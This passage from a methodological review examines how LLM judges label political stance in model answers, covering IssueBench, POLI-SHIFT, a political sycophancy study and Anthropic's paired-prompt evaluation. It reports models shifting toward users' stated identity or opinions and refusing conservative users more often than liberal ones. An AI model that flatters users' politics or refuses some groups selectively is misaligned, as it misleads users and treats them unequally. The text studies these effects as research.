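The published prompt also contains a mistake. Its definition of label 4, "mostly con", ends by calling its example "a core example of '2'", the label for "mostly pro". A judge that followed this literally would reverse the stance. Röttger and colleagues report that Llama almost never confused the two sides, so the mistake seems not to have affected its labels, but anyone reusing the prompt should correct it. The definitions also don't cover an answer that gives two-thirds of its space to one side, because "mostly" is for answers that are about 90% on one side and "neutral" is for roughly balanced answers without a clear tendency.

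Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the eight models under test, so it labelled its own answers. The study doesn't measure whether this affected the labels. The Llama models did differ most from the rest, but no pair of models differed by more than 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical shares of each label) to 1 (no labels in common).

### Direction and degree

The judge was better at deciding which side an answer took than how firmly, so the study's findings about direction are more reliable than those about firmness. With neutral wording, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's answers had the same label on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, that label was for one of the two sides.

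The judge may have lowered these counts by confusing "only" with "mostly". Suppose 60% of a model's answers on an issue are "mostly pro", and the judge labels a quarter of those "only pro". The "mostly pro" share falls to 45%, and the issue may no longer count as one where the model has a consistent stance, even though the judge put every answer on the correct side.

Another finding depends entirely on the weaker distinction, between "only" and "mostly". When GPT-4o-mini had to write positively, most of its answers were "mostly pro" on 77 issues, and when it had to write negatively, most were "mostly con" on 86. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models often add opposing views that the user didn't ask for. That is plausible, but the judge confuses "only" with "mostly" too often to measure precisely how common this is.

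The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 issues that also appear on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They scored both the models' answers and the votes from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share that opposed a position from the share that supported it. On average, the models' scores differed from those of Democratic voters by about 0.3 and from those of Republican voters by about 0.8. Labelling errors of the size measured in the pilot are unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

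The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the voters had to answer "yes" or "no" while the models could write a neutral text. A model that always writes a balanced essay scores 0, the same as a population in which half the people strongly support a policy and half strongly oppose it. The labels also record which points a text emphasises, and in the templates for raps or film scripts, that emphasis may belong to a character.

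### Averaging probabilities

Bhatia and colleagues used a different kind of score to follow a model's positions during training. They had 11 topics with 50 questions each, and the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o received the question, the answer and the topic, and chose "support", "neutral" or "oppose". The researchers kept the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each option, not just the option it chose, and rescaled the three so that they added up to 1. A topic's score is the average over its 250 answers:

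v(T) = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

With three invented answers, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Counting the most probable labels would give 67% support. Averaging the probabilities gives 52%, because GPT-4o's probabilities for answer B were spread across labels. Averaging makes the score more sensitive to gradual changes but harder to interpret, since a score of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers clearly support the topic or that GPT-4o gave every answer about a 50% probability of support. The score estimates the share of supporting answers only if GPT-4o's probabilities match how often its labels are right, which the published checks don't establish.

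The researchers then subtracted the score at one point in training from the score at a later point. On immigration, the neutral score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters rose by 0.38 when they trained it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When they trained it on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral score rose by only 0.01 and the support score by 0.15. Subtraction removes any error that stays constant, but an untrained model may ramble where a trained one answers directly, and GPT-4o could make different mistakes on the two kinds of text.

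Two of the authors checked 100 answers while seeing GPT-4o's probabilities, and they agreed with it on 92%. Seeing the judge's output probably inflated this figure, as in the ValuePrism reviews. The 95% interval is about 85% to 96%. The sample has only about nine answers per topic, too few to reveal that the judge fails on a single topic.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93.4% of them. So the results don't depend much on which of the two models is the judge, but both could be making the same mistakes.

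A shared mistake is quite possible for the vaguer topics. For example, GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", and its prompt contained only the name of the topic. When generating training data in another part of the study, the researchers defined supporting these values as supporting inclusive and non-traditional families, and opposing them as supporting traditional ones. A judge could reasonably label a defence of traditional marriage as "support", the reverse of the researchers' definition. The target "elections and politics" is even less clear. The immigration example discussed earlier avoids this difficulty because GPT-4o received "immigration" as the target, not the proposition in the question.

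### Scoring the training data

Bhatia and colleagues also scored the training collections to see whether models pick up stances from them. A program turned each of the 550 questions and each training item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then calculated the cosine similarity between each question and each item, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The researchers kept items with a similarity of at least 0.5 to a question and had GPT-4o label their stance on that question's topic.

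GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of WildChat passages as neutral and 67% of Alpaca passages as supportive. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral, and models trained on Alpaca tended to become more supportive. This fits the idea that models learn stances from their training data, but the evidence comes from only two datasets.

The same judge, GPT-4o, labelled both the training data and the models' answers. If it mistakes a helpful tone for support, it will do so both in Alpaca and in the answers of a model that has learned to imitate Alpaca. The two scores would then match even if neither text took a position. People reviewed 100 of the models' answers, but the study reports no human check of the retrieved passages. These passages are also harder to label because a conversation has two speakers. If a user asks for an essay against abortion and the chatbot declines, a judge asked for the stance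 of "the conversation" has to decide whose position counts.

Retrieval can miss passages too. Consider two invented items from a training collection:

- "Which year did Parliament pass the Immigration Act?"
- "The bakery was about to close until the Haile family arrived from Asmara, and now the whole village queues for their bread."

The quiz question, whose correct label is "neutral", is probably similar enough to a question about immigration for the program to retrieve it. The bakery story implies a favourable view of immigrants but may fall below the threshold, because it looks nothing like a policy question. Such a threshold is therefore likely to retrieve direct discussions and factual questions but miss implied stances. Changing it could change the share of neutral passages, but the study gives results only for 0.5.

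A researcher can estimate how much the search missed by having people read a random sample of the items below the threshold. Suppose the program retrieves 2,000 items from a collection of 200,000. If people find that five of 500 sampled items express a stance on the topic, about 1% of the 198,000 rejected items probably do. That would be about 1,980 missed items, nearly as many as the program retrieved.

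Even a correctly labelled passage may need a more specific label. The researchers took a random sample of 500 neutral passages from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% balanced discussions. A model trained on this data may therefore learn to refuse more often than it presents both sides.

Bhatia and colleagues also examined preference data, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. They measured how differently GPT-4o labelled the two answers with the Euclidean distance between their probabilities:

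d = √[ Σ (pₛ − qₛ)² ]

Here pₛ and qₛ are the probabilities of stance s for the preferred and the rejected answer. The distance is 0 if the two answers have identical stance probabilities, and about 1.41 if GPT-4o assigns a probability of 1 to one answer supporting the topic and to the other opposing it. Most pairs in two popular collections had very small distances, and the researchers concluded that training on such data would do little to change a model's stance.

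A judge that answered "neutral" too often would also produce small distances. But when the researchers used Qwen 2.5 72B to write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, GPT-4o's labels for many of those pairs were far apart. The judge can therefore detect obvious differences in stance, although it could still miss subtle ones in the ordinary collections.

More precise targets, like those in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, can reduce labelling errors, but they can't recover passages the search missed.

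### Telling a changed answer from a judge's mistake

When a model's score changes, either its answers have changed or the judge has labelled similar answers differently. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) collected data that helps separate these two causes. Their POLI-SHIFT test contains pairs of questions that differ only in politically contested terms. One pair asks whether the United Kingdom should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", or to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation".

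Ten models responded in two formats. In multiple choice, they rated a statement on a five-point scale, so no judge was necessary. In free text, they wrote up to 50 words, and three judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers used the median of the three scores. They counted a reversal when the two wordings put a model's answers on opposite sides of the midpoint:

| How the answers were scored | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
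|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no judge | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Free text, median of three judges | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Free text, Gemma 3 27B alone | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Free text, Command A alone | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Free text, Llama 4 Scout alone | 20.5% | 11.3% |

The paper's main figures, 16.9% for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, are averages of the first two rows. Each average combines a result that needs no judge with one that depends heavily on the choice of judge.

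The multiple-choice reversals must come from the models themselves. Random variation in a model's answers could cause some of them, but for five of the seven open-weight models, repeating a question moved the answer across the midpoint for at most 2.6% of the prompts in this test. The closed models varied widely around their average. GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%.

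The choice of judge matters much more in free text. For the three closed models, the judges' median score gives about four reversals among 345 pairs, while Llama 4 Scout's scores alone give about 39. Llama may use the midpoint less often than the other two judges. An answer scored exactly 3 is on neither side and can't be part of a reversal, so a judge that assigns hedged answers to a side will find more reversals.

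Random mistakes by the judges can't explain most of these reversals. Such mistakes would produce about as many reversals against the wording as with it, but reversals against the wording made up at most 1.0% of pairs under any of the four scoring rules.

A consistent reaction by the judges to the contested terms is harder to rule out. The researchers hid the question's wording and the model's name from the judges, but an answer can repeat "the Kiev regime" and reveal which wording the model received. A judge might then score that answer as more hostile to Ukraine even if it recommends the same assistance as an answer without the phrase. A researcher could test for this by replacing the contested terms in the answers with neutral ones and having the judges score the answers again.

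Average differences were much less sensitive to the choice of judge than reversals were. With any single judge, all ten models still shifted toward the wording they received, and the estimates differed from those based on the median by an average of 0.09 points on the five-point scale. That error is small relative to most of the effects, but not the smallest. Claude Haiku 5.5's shift in free text was 0.32 points using the median and 0.13 using Gemma alone.

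Across all ten models, pairs of judges put an answer in the same category (for, neutral or against) 61% to 72% of the time. They agreed 70% to 78% of the time on open-weight models but only 40% to 58% on closed ones. Three members of the research team also scored 200 answers, and their median was in the same category as the judges' median for 80.5% of them. All 200 answers came from open-weight models, so the human check left out the closed models, on which the judges disagreed most. All three judges were also among the models being tested.

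### Shifts created by the scoring formula

Another part of POLI-SHIFT tested whether models accept political assumptions built into a question. In the multiple-choice version, a model rated separate statements from each side. One statement claimed that immigrants to the United States pay more in tax than they get back in benefits, and another claimed that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from Americans. The researchers reversed the ratings of the anti-immigration statements, so that disagreeing with them counted as pro-immigration. They then subtracted the average score for one set from the average for the other.

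Let A be a model's average agreement with the statements in favour and B its average agreement with the statements against, both from 1 to 5. Reversing B gives 6 − B, so

measured shift = A − (6 − B) = A + B − 6

A model that mildly agrees with everything has A = 4 and B = 4, which gives a shift of 2 points. The formula makes the model look highly suggestible, although it may just tend to agree. A person could also accept both statements without contradiction, by believing that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigrants lower wages.

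For the open-weight models, A was 4.29 and B was 2.47, a shift of 0.76. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues broke the results down by topic and country and found that the models agreed with both sets of statements in 19.9% of cases on average. Those cases accounted for 38.0% of the total shift, so they describe the result as a difference in agreement, not as proof that the models changed their position on a policy.

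### What a correlation with human ratings can show

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* measured how far 13 models move toward a user's identity or stated opinion. Three judges scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the study averaged their scores. The judges saw the topic, some background facts and the response, but not the user's identity or opinion, so neither could directly influence their scores.

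To check the scores, three volunteers from the authors' laboratory who hadn't worked on the study rated 100 responses from −3 to +3. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the judges' average scores. With 100 responses, the 95% interval is about 0.49 to 0.73. The squared correlation implies that the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the volunteers' average ratings.

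The researchers deliberately drew all 100 responses from the condition in which the judges agreed with each other least, where the user gave both an identity and an opinion. When the models received neither, the correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.91. The judges may therefore match human ratings better in the rest of the study, but the check didn't cover the other conditions. In describing the check, the researchers also don't report how well the three volunteers agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between volunteers and judges came from the judges' errors.

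A correlation also doesn't measure whether the judges use the scale correctly. It would stay the same if every score were three points higher or twice as large. The researchers remove any constant addition when they subtract a model's baseline, but doubling every score would still double every measured shift.

One of the study's examples suggests that judges can exaggerate how far a response leans. A user opposed stricter air quality rules, and Llama 3.3 70B answered that such rules can burden small businesses and families. It also called the rules well-intentioned, suggested a more balanced approach that considers the environment too, and proposed support for affected businesses. The judges gave the response an average of +8.5, although the prompt reserves +8 to +10 for responses that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. Many readers would probably place it on the right but closer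 to the middle.

The study's averages over hundreds of responses are more trustworthy than any single score because random errors partly cancel out. The researchers advise caution about the exact size of the shifts in this condition.

### Tests by AI developers

AI developers also publish political evaluations of their own models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released one in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". Anthropic says it has published a political bias assessment for each model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025.

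Anthropic's evaluation uses paired prompts, which request the same kind of text from opposite political perspectives. An invented example is "Argue that the curfew should stay" and "Argue that the curfew should end". A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for the curfew and two vague sentences against it, the pair isn't even-handed. Anthropic measures hedging separately, on a scale from 1 (a clear and confident argument) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to find). It also counts refusals.

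This test avoids some of the difficulties of labelling stance. Each prompt specifies which side to argue, so the judge doesn't have to infer a position from an ambiguous text or decide what a neutral position on the curfew would be. But the test doesn't show which side a model takes when the user doesn't ask for one. A model could argue both sides equally well on request and still favour the curfew in every essay on a neutrally worded topic.

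IssueBench contains both kinds of prompt. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote entirely positive texts about a neutrally worded issue, the less often it wrote entirely negative ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). It consistently complied with negative wording on 197 of the 212 issues and with positive wording on 167. Some of that difference is desirable, since the issues include racism and domestic violence.

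The same Claude model graded the answers of Anthropic's models and those of competitors, so a preference for familiar writing could have affected the comparison. As a partial check, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Staff examined those cases and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, so the judges differed partly because they applied the definition differently. Anthropic considers this GPT-5's mistake. That seems reasonable if the test is meant to measure whether a model engages equally with both requests, but the same pair might be rated differently in a test of neutral tone.

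Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. The article also reports that OpenAI's own tests, published a month earlier, found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its previous models. Because the two companies used different methods, their results can't be used to rank their models against each other.

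In a part of the sycophancy study inspired by OpenAI's evaluation, the judges also marked whether responses were one-sided in particular ways. When a user stated an opinion, the share of responses that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. These marks can reveal bias that a stance label misses, such as when a response sounds moderate but omits every argument for the other side. The human check covered only the stance scores, so the accuracy of these marks is unknown.

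### Why clear prose is easier to label, and when it isn't

An AI model's answer is often easier to label than a tweet. The question put to the model is known, so the target is rarely in doubt. The answer usually names its subject, gives reasons in complete sentences, and contains little slang or sarcasm. The two IssueBench annotators agreed on 97.2% of answers even with six labels, while average agreement among SemEval's annotators was 73.1% before the organisers removed the disputed tweets. The two datasets also had different annotators and instructions, which could explain part of this gap.

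Even a grammatical answer is hard to score when it avoids a clear position. In POLI-SHIFT, pairs of human annotators gave the same score on the five-point scale only 54.5% of the time, and put the answer in the same category 75.9% of the time. One annotator chose the midpoint noticeably more often than the others, apparently for answers that hedged or declined to take a position. Hedging may also explain why the judges agreed so little about the closed models. If most of a model's answers are near the midpoint, a one-point difference often changes the category.

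Annotators may disagree about how to label an answer like this invented one: "People should generally be free to criticise their government, though many countries restrict speech that incites violence, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line." One may choose "support" because it endorses the general principle, while another may choose "neutral" because most of the sentence is about exceptions and disagreement. A "mostly support" label would help only if the instructions explain how much qualification makes a mildly supportive answer neutral.

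The same "neutral" label can also be applied to different kinds of two-sided answers. One answer might present the best arguments for and against a policy, while another says the policy is good for cities and bad for villages. The second takes a position on each part of the question, so if the pipeline's proposition mentions only cities, the correct label is "support".

Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but pipelines count them in different ways. Suppose a model gives 40 supporting answers, 10 opposing ones, 20 balanced ones and 30 refusals:

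| Treatment of refusals | Support | Neutral | Support minus opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate label, as in IssueBench | 40% | 20% | +30 points |
| Counted as neutral, as in Bhatia and colleagues' study | 40% | 50% | +30 points |
| Left out, as in POLI-SHIFT | 57% | 29% | +43 points |

The judge labels every answer correctly in all three rows, so formulas that correct for labelling errors would not remove the difference. The researcher has to decide which of these quantities fits the research question and report the number of refusals with it.

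Leaving refusals out is riskiest when a model refuses one group more often than another. When POLI-SHIFT's prompts described the user, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first declined to answer 25.5% of the prompts from conservative users and 16.2% of those from liberal users. After up to five retries of each failed prompt, its answers to liberal users were 0.615 points more liberal than its answers to conservative users. The difference was similar, at 0.579 points, when the comparison included only the questions and user profiles for which it had answered both groups. But if the missing answers had taken the most extreme possible values, the difference could have been anywhere from −0.045 to 1.146. For GPT-6 Luna, which eventually gave a usable answer to almost every prompt, that range was only 0.676 to 0.682.
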